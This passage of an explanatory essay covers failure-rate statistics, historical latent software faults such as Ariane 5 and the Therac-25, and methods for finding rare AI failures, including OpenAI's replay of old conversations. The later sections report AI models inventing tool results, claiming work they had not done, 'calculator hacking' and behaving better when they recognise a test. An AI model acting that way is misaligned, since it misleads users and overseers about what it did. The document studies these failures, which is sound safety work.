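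Suppose developers record failures for a million uses of the invented system with 1,110 faults, a thousand of which each cause a failure only once in a billion uses. They repair nothing and treat each fault as one kind of failure. They should expect to see about 74 kinds, 38 of them exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next use shows a new kind is then 38 in a million, or about one in 26,000, which matches the true chance.

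This is also the expected failure rate after a million uses if developers repair each fault when it first appears, because the only faults left are those that have not yet appeared. Developers can therefore estimate how much of the failure rate comes from unseen faults without knowing how many there are or how often each one causes a failure.

The estimate doesn't measure severity, though. About 37 of the 38 kinds seen once come from the once-in-a-million faults, and only about one comes from the thousand rarest. Without those thousand faults, the estimate would fall only from 38 to 37 in a million. But if the rarest failures are the million-fold disasters of the earlier example, removing them would cut the expected harm from unseen kinds by more than 99.9%.

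Good-Turing has other limits. If no failures have appeared, *N*₁ is zero and so is the estimate, which makes the rule of three the safer guide. The estimate also depends on how developers sort failures into kinds. If they file every false statement under "factual error", few kinds will appear only once, and the next use will seem unlikely to reveal a new kind. And the estimate covers only the next use, so developers need other methods to predict what a hundred times as many uses will reveal.

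### What voids the evidence

Engineers disagree about whether to calculate software failure rates this way at all. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) contrasts two major standards. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 allows the approach and calls for up to three billion failure-free hours at 95% confidence. The aviation standard DO-178C states that the available methods do not give results people can have confidence in. Daniels and Tudor side with the aviation standard, mainly because they think real software seldom meets the assumptions behind the mathematics.

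One assumption is that each use is an independent trial. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run without failure for 35,040 hours, through 28 February 2020, and fail the next day. Running a million copies would not reveal the fault any sooner, because they would all fail on the same day. In another of their examples, a program counts its own runs and works correctly 65,535 times before the counter returns to zero and causes a failure.

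Bishop and colleagues reply to the broader objection that software failures aren't random. They argue that a faulty program will fail whenever the same circumstances recur, but nobody knows in advance which circumstances those are or when they will arise. This seems to me to justify using probability, but not counting hours.

 In the leap-year example, the number that matters is how many leap days the record contains, and it contains none.

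Dependence can also come from users. If a million conversations come from 10,000 people who each ask for much the same thing 100 times, then for a failure that depends on the request, the record is equivalent to closer to 10,000 independent uses than a million. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from three in a million to about three in 10,000.

A record without failures also proves less when usage changes. Suppose a chatbot has had a million conversations without a failure, 1% of them in Spanish, and the developer then launches it in Spain. Only 10,000 of those conversations resemble the new ones, so the upper bound on the failure rate for users in Spain is three in 10,000.

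If people or monitoring programs notice only a fraction *d* of failures, this bound weakens to 3/(*dn*), just as the bound on reliability growth weakens in proportion. If they notice one failure in a thousand, a million uses without a report could still include about 3,000 failures. If nobody would recognise the failure, *d* is zero and the record gives no bound.

Finally, the evidence applies to the version that produced it. The UK nuclear industry restarts the count after any change. Daniels and Tudor would do the same unless engineers can justify keeping the earlier data. Engineers may be able to do this for a small change to an isolated part of a program, but it is harder for a retrained language model.

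### Robotaxis and the 275 million miles

Self-driving cars are a case where large-scale use did answer an important safety question. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American policy institute, had calculated in advance how much driving this would take. It started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to cover 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

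That figure assumes a perfect record. Estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars' death rate really were 20% lower than the human one, they would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating that it was lower. If it were 5% lower, they would need 215 billion. Injuries are far more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test-driving them before release, and recommended pilot studies and regulations that could change as evidence came in.

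Most of the evidence has come after release. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Compared with its estimate for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, it reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. That works out to about three of these most serious crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them.

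An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. The researchers removed hundreds of duplicate records from companies' crash reports for 2021 to 2024, and tried to adjust for companies reporting minor crashes more fully than ordinary drivers do (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*). They found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

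It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo has driven close to 275 million miles, but its figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they do not show that there were no deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, too few for a precise comparison. Demonstrating a 20% improvement would take 11 billion miles, about 40 times what Waymo has driven.

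The software has also changed over time. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warned that every update could invalidate earlier experience, and that updates might come weekly. He also noted that human crash rates vary with conditions, so companies can choose a flattering comparison. Quartz (2026) put Waymo's total at over 220 million miles through March, so the fleet was adding roughly 4 million a week that spring. Suppose only one week's driving counted for each version. At the rate in Waymo's human benchmark, 4 million miles would produce about 15 injury crashes. At the Waymo cars' average rate, they would produce about three, and that difference is very unlikely to be luck. But even at the human rate, there would be fewer than one crash with serious injury or death, so a week without any would be very weak evidence that the cars are safer in that respect.

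Waymo has also expanded onto freeways, which its human benchmarks exclude. It began taking passengers on them in California in November 2025. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that California restricted this service in May 2026 after problems at construction zones. Waymo made corrections and gradually brought freeway rides back from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. The state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, citing this incident and a car that had tried to get around police vehicles slowing traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It said the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have appeared in its crash statistics even if those had covered freeways.

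## Latent defects in safety-critical systems that surfaced under rare triggers

Waymo's trouble at construction zones surfaced within about six months of its cars starting to carry passengers on freeways, but faults in other safety-critical systems have stayed latent for many years. Investigators have often worked out exactly what the fault was, what triggered it and why earlier use had not revealed it. This is much harder to do when the system is a language model.

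### Triggers that were merely improbable

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. The trouble began in Ohio, where three of the utility FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut off. Operators in the control room didn't know, because their alarm software had stopped working without any sign of failure.

The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes the fault as a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes run in a particular order. Two processes could write to the same data within a window of milliseconds, and the damaged data sent the alarm program into an endless loop. GE Energy, the software's maker, had recorded more than three million hours of operation without the fault occurring. Engineers took about eight weeks to find it, and reproduced it only by slowing the program with deliberate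 delays.

By the rule of three, three million hours without a failure imply with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million hours. But more than 100 utilities used the software, and 100 systems running continuously accumulate about 876,000 hours a year. GE's record was therefore compatible with nearly one such failure a year among its customers, even though any single utility could reasonably expect never to see one.

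The failure was worse because nothing alerted the operators to it. Unprocessed events piled up until the server crashed, and then the backup server crashed too. More than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect that they had lost their alarms, according to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) from NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid. Meanwhile, they discounted phone calls warning them about the state of their own lines.

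GE Energy (2004) objected to accounts that named its software as the cause of the blackout, and the official US-Canadian investigation mainly blamed FirstEnergy for poor communication, inadequate training and untrimmed trees. Both points are fair, since losing the alarms might have done little harm on a quiet afternoon. GE still sent a patch to all its customers, although the failure had not appeared anywhere else.

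This rare fault contributed to a blackout across eight states and part of Canada. Even so, Joe Weiss, a control-system security consultant, told The Register that it made more sense to work on likelier problems than to look for something so infrequent. Adams had given IBM's customers similar advice.

Five years later, an Airbus A330 flying as Qantas flight 72 suddenly pitched nose-down near Western Australia. The movement threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling and injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated and found a fault in how the flight computers filtered bad data (*In-flight upset*, 2011).

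The aircraft had three units that measured its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If either of the two main readings differed sharply from the others, the computers used a stored earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This handled almost every false reading, but not repeated spikes from the same unit 1.2 seconds apart. On this flight, one unit began sending such spikes, probably because it attached the value of one measurement to the label of another.

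A330s and the closely related A340s had flown more than 28 million hours without any other pitch-down of this kind. The units had produced spikes like these on only three known occasions in 128 million hours of operation. One, in 2006, involved the same unit on the same aircraft, and the flight continued without an upset. Investigators never established what triggered the spikes.

The ATSB concluded that the fault occurred no more often than certification rules allow for an effect classed as hazardous but not catastrophic. An accident like this one could therefore happen to an aircraft that met its safety standard. Airbus gave crews a procedure for dealing with a faulty unit and redesigned the filter, which should prevent the same accident from recurring.

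On 28 August 2023, a single unusual flight plan shut down Britain's flight-planning system, which had handled more than 15 million plans over five years. NATS (2023), the company that runs most UK air traffic control, traced the failure to two different navigation points in the plan that had the same name. The software could not process the plan, so it stopped, and the backup stopped as well. Controllers then had to process plans by hand, and airlines cancelled more than 1,500 flights and lost over £100 million, according to iTnews' *Duplicate waypoint name caused UK air traffic outage*.

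NATS reported that safety was maintained throughout, and Computer Weekly noted that the primary system had acted as programmed when it put itself into maintenance mode. Stopping was a safe response to data the software could not interpret, but its designers had not made it set aside one problematic flight plan and continue with the rest. iTnews called the event a one-in-15-million chance, which describes how often such a plan had arrived. If someone had submitted the same plan again before NATS fixed the software, the system would probably have stopped again.

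### Triggers that came with a change of use

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996, because of a fault that earlier use could never have revealed. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traced the loss to navigation software that engineers had taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the navigation unit shut down.

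The rocket carried a backup unit, but it ran identical software and had failed for the same reason a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer then read diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

The faulty calculation aligned the navigation unit before launch and had no use in flight. Ariane 4's engineers let it run for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that they could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they had needed to do once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but its engineers kept it so that the two rockets would share software. The Board presumed they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4, so the software's good record was part of the reason the fault survived.

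Engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables whose conversion could fail. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. They were right about Ariane 4, where the velocity figure could not reach the limit during those 40 seconds, so more Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the defect.

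Testing the inertial reference system with Ariane 5's planned flight path would have revealed the fault, but the project's partners had agreed to leave that path out of the system's specification, and nobody ran the test. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended switching off the alignment function at lift-off, testing real equipment with realistic flight data, and requiring every sensor to keep sending its best estimate.

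The US Army's Patriot missile system met new conditions too, but this time users saw the warning signs. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), from the auditing office of the US Congress, explains that the computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count with only 24 bits of precision. One tenth has no exact form in binary, so every tick added a tiny error. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks:

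3,600,000 × 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

This moved the area in which the radar looked for the missile by 687 metres. The error had mattered much less in the conditions engineers designed the Patriot for. They expected it to defend Europe against aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and to run for only a few hours before moving. In the Gulf it stayed in place and faced missiles travelling at about 3,750 miles per hour. The shift grows in proportion to both running time and the target's speed, so each change made the fault more dangerous.

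Israeli commanders used data recorders on their Patriots. American commanders had portable recorders available but didn't use them because they feared the recorders could make the system shut down unexpectedly. On 11 February the Army received Israeli data showing that the search area had shifted by 20% after eight hours of running. The system would lose a Scud when the shift reached 50%, which would take about 20 hours if the shift grew in proportion to running time. Army officials did not calculate this limit because they assumed that other users weren't running their systems for that long.

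Army officials released corrected software for the Patriot system on 16 February. Five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system every few hours would have cleared the error, and each restart took only 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The officials had diagnosed and fixed the fault in time, but they had not delivered the fix or told the crews how to work around the fault until it arrived.

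A software change can also turn a familiar condition into a trigger. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched down without a command from its pilots. It diverted to Tampa, where some passengers went to hospital, according to Runway Girl Network's *EASA issues Emergency AD for software fix on A320 Family aircraft*. Airbus (2025) found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need. A320s had flown through solar radiation for decades, but EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, attributed the susceptibility to a software update.

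EASA judged that, at worst, the fault could move the elevators far enough to exceed the aircraft's structural strength. ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025) reported that Airbus requested immediate changes on about 6,000 aircraft. EASA ordered airlines to make them within days. Regulators and engineers had acted to protect a whole fleet about a month after one non-fatal incident. This is a strong example of learning from use, although an earlier attempt to improve the software had apparently created the fault.

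### Faults that another safeguard had hidden

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, nobody officially investigated the accidents. Leveson and Turner pieced together the standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

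The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. Making X-rays took an electron beam about 100 times stronger than electron treatment did, with a target and a filter placed between the beam and the patient. These sat on a turntable, so the strong beam was dangerous whenever the turntable was in the wrong position. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software.

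In March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays by mistake, changed it to electrons and returned to the bottom of the screen. If an operator did all this within about eight seconds, while the machine was setting its magnets, the software moved the turntable to the position for electrons but kept the machine's other settings for X-rays. The patient should have received a dose of 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months later. The display had shown an underdose because so much radiation overwhelmed the detectors.

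The clinic had treated more than 500 patients with the machine over two years. With practice, its operator had begun typing faster, which made her more likely to trigger the failure. AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the failure. After a second patient received a fatal overdose in April, the hospital's physicist worked with the operator until they could produce the error at will. AECL's engineers could reproduce it only after he explained how fast they had to type.

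The Therac-20 contained the same fault as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, its fuses and breakers tripped as often as three times a week when new students began using it, and then not at all for months. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, the physicist there, found that the students' unusual ways of editing were triggering the fault. The machine's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the fault had been only a nuisance. It had caused visible failures ever since the centre acquired the machine, but nobody had connected them with a danger to patients.

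This supports the security-minded habit of investigating harmless failures. It also suggests that doing so can be hard, since blown fuses are ordinary and the Therac-25 often stopped for minor reasons. One clinic reported an average of 40 malfunctions on some days from low dose rates alone.

In January 1987, a different fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington. The software checked the turntable only when a certain variable was not zero, and a routine added one to that variable on each pass. The variable could not exceed 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. An operator pressed a button at exactly that moment, and the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

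AECL corrected this with a small change, setting the variable to a fixed number. But it had already corrected one supposed cause after another. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, it blamed a switch, although it had never observed the switch failing. It modified the switch and claimed an improvement of at least 100,000-fold. Leveson reports that AECL later cited that figure as evidence that its machine could not have caused an earlier burn at Yakima. Eventually AECL added a circuit that stopped the beam after a single dangerous pulse and an interlock on the turntable. Both worked independently of the software, so they protected patients from software faults that nobody had found.

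| Case | Fault | Trigger | Earlier use | Why earlier use did not reveal the fault | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, Tyler, 1986 | Software missed quick corrections | Editing within about 8 seconds | Over 500 patients at the clinic | Trigger needed a fast operator; interlocks hid the danger on the Therac-20 | Software fixes and hardware interlocks |
| Patriot, 1991 | Clock error that grew with running time | About 100 hours without a restart | Runs of a few hours, by design | Error stayed small in short runs | Corrected time calculation |
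| Ariane 5, 1996 | Number too large for its format | Faster build-up of horizontal velocity | Ariane 4 flights with the same type of unit | Ariane 4 could not reach the limit | Board called for removal of the function in flight and realistic tests |
| Blackout, 2003 | Race condition in alarm software | Two processes writing within milliseconds | Over 3 million hours | Very narrow timing window | Patch for over 100 utilities |
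| Qantas 72, 2008 | Filter could not handle repeated spikes | Spikes 1.2 seconds apart | Over 28 million flight hours | Rare unit failure had to coincide with particular timing | New filter |
| UK air traffic control, 2023 | Software could not handle a duplicate name | One flight plan | Over 15 million plans | No earlier plan had the same combination | Fix to prevent a recurrence |
| Airbus A320, 2025 | Susceptibility from a software update | Probably intense solar radiation | Decades for the aircraft, less for the update | Earlier software lacked the fault | Changes to about 6,000 aircraft |

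More hours of the same use would probably have revealed the alarm fault eventually, and more flight plans would have revealed the fault at NATS. To find the Ariane 5 fault, engineers had to ask what the earlier flights had in common and whether the new one would share it. The Therac-20's users already had evidence of a fault, because fuses had blown, but they needed a reason to investigate.

These cases can't show how often dangerous faults survive long use, because people remember and study the systems that failed. Many systems with equally long records may have had no such fault. But the cases do show that a system can run for millions of hours without trouble and still contain a dangerous fault.

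### From fly-fix-fly to hazard analysis

Early aircraft designers learned mainly by a method engineers later called fly-fix-fly. They flew an aircraft, investigated when it crashed, corrected the cause and flew again. This worked reasonably well for aircraft because each design made many flights and a crash destroyed only one machine.

Learning from deployment suited ballistic missiles badly because each missile could fly only once, test flights were few and expensive, and the missiles were meant to carry nuclear warheads. In 1963 and 1964, four American Atlas F missiles exploded in their silos during exercises. Engineers on the missile programmes therefore developed system safety, the practice of identifying how a system could cause harm and designing against it before anyone uses the system. The US military made this a general requirement in 1969.

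One of their main tools was the fault tree, which Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. An analyst starts with the accident, such as an unintended launch, and works backwards through everything that could cause it. If several things must go wrong together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, and if any one of them is enough, adding the probabilities gives a rough total.

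Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose a navigation unit fails once in 10,000 flights. If a rocket has two units that fail independently, both should fail together once in 100 million flights. If both run the same software on the same data, they fail together once in 10,000 flights. Ariane's designers had planned for random hardware failures, which a duplicate unit protects against well, but the duplicate didn't help because both units had the same design mistake.

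In system safety, engineers should remove a hazard if they can, add a protective device if they can't, and rely on warnings and instructions only as a last resort. After the Tyler accidents, AECL started with instructions instead, with a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap from the "up" key and tape the switch open.

This kind of analysis can find a fault that drivers or patients would otherwise discover. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes a car whose airbags would have gone off if the driver braked with the radio on while a rear window was moving. Engineers found the fault by simulating the electronics, and no manufacturer had to recall cars.

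But safety analyses can also fail to catch the defect. In its 1983 fault tree for the Therac-25, AECL excluded programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without giving a reason. Airbus and its suppliers reviewed the A330's flight controls, assessed their safety and ran simulations, but none of this revealed the problem with repeated spikes. Ariane's engineers identified the dangerous variable but concluded that it was safe.

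The National Research Council recommended that developers state exactly what they claim about a system and what they assume about its surroundings. Engineers can then check those assumptions whenever the system's use changes. They could easily have checked whether the system in the Gulf would restart every few hours, and whether Ariane 5's horizontal velocity would stay below the limit. But it is harder for developers to write down assumptions they don't realise they are making.

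### What made aviation's learning work

Commercial aviation is the best answer to the security objection. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague estimated that a passenger's risk of being killed fell roughly 39-fold, from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to about one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Learning from accidents explains only part of this improvement, since better engines, navigation and analysis before flight also contributed. But investigators' findings shaped much of the progress, with recent examples including the changes made after Qantas 72 and the JetBlue incident.

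Aviation had to build institutions so that airlines could learn from each other's near misses. In 1974, a United Airlines crew descended too early on the way to Washington's Dulles airport and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA began running a confidential reporting system in 1976, so that pilots could describe near misses to the whole industry with some protection from punishment. The law also requires airlines and manufacturers to report serious problems.

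When the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine was overdosing patients, American rules required manufacturers to report injuries but did not require hospitals to do so. Leveson and Turner cite a government finding that the regulator learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. A physicist at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, says that when he asked the manufacturer, AECL, about other overdoses, its staff told him they knew of none. Congress extended the reporting duty to hospitals in 1990. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* reports that even after this change, perhaps only one device failure in 40 was reaching regulators. It also reports that badly designed software led to fatal overdoses from a radiation machine in Panama in 2001.

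Investigators also need independence. The ATSB is separate from the companies and regulators it examines, and its purpose is to explain accidents without assigning blame. It cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations, but recipients must reply in writing within 90 days and explain any they reject. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* found that no government agency had the job of investigating software failures in general, and that many companies withheld basic information about their defects.

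Aircraft designs also change slowly. Airbus developed the A330's flight controls in 1991 and 1992, and they were still in service when Qantas 72 had its accident in 2008. The industry could therefore learn from thousands of aircraft with much the same design. A crash may kill hundreds of people, but the industry can still investigate it and repair the rest of the fleet.

California passed a law in 2025 that requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. These laws mainly cover severe events, while aviation reporting also covers near misses. The fuses in Chicago would not have counted as a serious incident under most definitions.

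Independent investigation of AI is much weaker. Transport investigators can examine a self-driving car crash, but no permanent body seems to have similar powers over AI model failures in general. Usually the developer investigates its own model and decides what to publish. OpenAI's account of pausing and retraining its long-running model was useful, but no outside investigator had to agree with its explanation.

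Developers often replace major versions of an AI model within months, whereas an aircraft design lasts decades. They can therefore fix faults sooner, but each version gathers less operating experience, and an update can add a fault, as one apparently did on the A320.

In other respects, AI developers are better placed than the engineers in these cases. They can record exactly what a model received and produced, whereas the American Patriots ran without recorders and the Therac-25 kept little history because its memory was limited. They can test a suspect input thousands of times without building new hardware, which another rocket launch would require. When they host a model themselves, they can withdraw or replace it everywhere within hours, while the corrected Patriot software took ten days to reach Dhahran.

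These advantages help only after someone has recognised a failure, and they help most when the damage is still limited. A chatbot's bad answer usually affects one person. But developers run many copies of the same model, so a single trigger could make them all fail together, as one flight plan stopped both of NATS's systems. If those copies control payments, infrastructure or other software, the first failure could cause far more damage than one aircraft can.

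## Whether hundreds of millions of users make rare AI failures observable

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) put the company's combined audience at 1.2 billion weekly users. If each user had only one conversation a week, there would be about 170 million conversations a day, and a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would happen about 17 times a day. GE Energy's alarm software ran for more than three million hours before its fault appeared, while at that rate users would have three million conversations in about 25 minutes.

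The number of users is probably the strongest practical argument for learning from deployment. With hundreds of millions of users, few failures are too rare to happen, but people observe far fewer failures than occur.

### From an occurrence to a diagnosis

Imagine a service with a billion conversations a day and a failure that occurs once in 10 million, or 100 times a day. Suppose users notice 10% of these failures and report 1% of the ones they notice, and developers correctly diagnose 10% of the reports:

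100 × 0.10 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.01 diagnoses a day

Developers can then expect one correct diagnosis every 100 days, during which the failure will have happened 10,000 times. There is a 37% chance that they get no correct diagnosis in those 100 days. They would need about 300 days for a 95% chance of at least one, and by then they may have replaced the model.

These percentages are invented, and the real ones depend heavily on the failure. If a chatbot told people who asked about cleaning products to drink them, perhaps half the users would notice, a fifth of those would report it, and developers would understand half the reports. Developers would then diagnose five of the same 100 occurrences each day, though one screenshot on social media might be enough to alert them.

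An unremarkable failure is hard to find among other complaints. In the first example, users report it about once every ten days. If they complain about one conversation in 100,000 for any reason, developers receive 100,000 complaints in that time, only one of them about this failure. An investigator may also be unable to reproduce it, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and the same request can get a good answer the next time.

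People also have little reason to return to a chatbot to complain about something that happened later. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with the AI model Claude, makes this point about users who realise they have acted against their own values.

Because the rates at each step multiply, a tenfold improvement in any of them has the same effect as ten times as many users. If a developer made reporting so easy that users reported 10% of the failures they noticed, instead of 1%, it would get a diagnosis every ten days. This is presumably much easier than finding ten times as many users.

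### Searching a billion conversations automatically

Developers don't have to wait for users to complain. They can run a detector, usually another AI model, over every conversation. Suppose the detector has 90% recall, meaning that it flags 90% of real failures, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. On a day with a billion conversations and 100 failures, it produces

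true alarms: 100 × 0.9 = 90

false alarms: about 1,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000,000

Only about one alarm in 11,000 is real. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each, reviewing one day's alarms would take about 83,000 hours, a full working day for more than 10,000 people. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to limit false alarms to about one in 11 million conversations.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares detecting rare unsafe conversations to testing for a rare disease. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A developer who wants to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations has to accept some false alarms.

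Even so, the detector makes the search feasible for a large company. A flagged conversation is 900 times as likely to contain the failure as a random one, so for a 95% chance of seeing at least one real case, reviewers need to read about 33,000 flagged conversations instead of 30 million random ones.

A second detector could shorten the search further. If it were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 1,000 false alarms and 81 true ones. But two detectors are likely to wrongly flag the same conversations, such as a novelist's questions about poison, just as Ariane 5's duplicate navigation units both failed from the same software error. If the detectors agreed on even a tenth of the false alarms, about 100,000 would remain.

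Detectors also miss failures. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT has sometimes shown content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier (a program that sorts content into categories) rated the content as less serious than it was. Someone also has to specify what a detector should look for, which is difficult when nobody has thought of the failure yet.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

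OpenAI researchers have tried to use old conversations to find new failures and forecast how common they will be. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026).

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
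2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has described before.
4. An AI grader counts how often each known kind occurs, which gives a forecast for real use.
5. After the release, the researchers repeat the measurements on real conversations and compare.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, involving four GPT-5-series models. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hateful content, encouraging unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, inventing tool results and claiming to have finished work that the model had not done.

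The method was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them, or 92%. OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that have caused problems before, was right in seven. With the other kinds of misbehaviour included, the simulation predicted the right direction for 84% of large changes.

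Its forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered in advance a hypothesis that their forecasts would beat simply assuming no change from the previous model. The results didn't support it. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average, partly because many rates had hardly changed. GPT-5.4 was already in use when the team fixed its forecasts, but the test was reasonably fair because nobody on the team had looked at the real results.

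Models may behave better when they recognise a test. They rarely recognise the simulation as one, which is an advantage over ordinary tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified as tests 5.1% of the simulated conversations, 5.4% of the real ones and about 99% or more of the conventional tests.

The researchers also calculated how rare a new kind of misbehaviour could be before they would miss it. They had about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, and they assumed that their audit would always find a new kind if it appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted no more than a 5% chance of missing any of them, so the chance of missing each one could be at most 0.5%. A failure that should appear 20 times on average has about that chance of appearing fewer than ten times:

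20/700,000 ≈ 0.00286%, or about one reply in 35,000

The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. But a failure just below the audit's detection threshold would still happen more than 28,000 times in a billion replies. The rule of three would give a threshold almost seven times lower, because it assumes that one example is enough to detect a failure. Requiring ten examples seems sensible, since an auditor can easily dismiss one odd reply, but it is harder to defend the assumption that an audit never misses a failure that appears ten times.

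The main evidence for the audit is a behaviour called calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. According to a retrospective test, the audit would have found this before release. That is encouraging because the method had no specific description of the problem, but this was the only significant new misbehaviour that the researchers knew of in these releases, and it was common. Williams and colleagues called the result limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity.

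Calculator hacking was also their worst forecast for GPT-5.4. They predicted 1.7 cases in 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, which is 21 times as many. Reusing the previous model's rate of 11 would have been wrong by a factor of about three. They attributed most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real service. They estimated that with a perfect simulation, the forecast for every category would have been within a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that better engineering could fix much of the problem.

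The sample excluded Temporary Chats, employees, business accounts, conversations with attached files, the coding agent Codex, and programs that use OpenAI's models through its API. It included only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers also simulated one reply at a time, so they could not see a conversation go wrong gradually because of the new model's earlier replies.

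They wrote that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They would need 200 million conversations to expect the 20 examples that their threshold requires. They suggested deliberately sampling riskier conversations and correcting for the bias, one of several statistical ways to estimate rare failures from smaller samples. But they warned that this would not be enough if a new model's abilities caused failures that old conversations do not trigger.

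Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is surprisingly accurate for such old conversations, so independent researchers can check at least the more common failures.

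### The method in use

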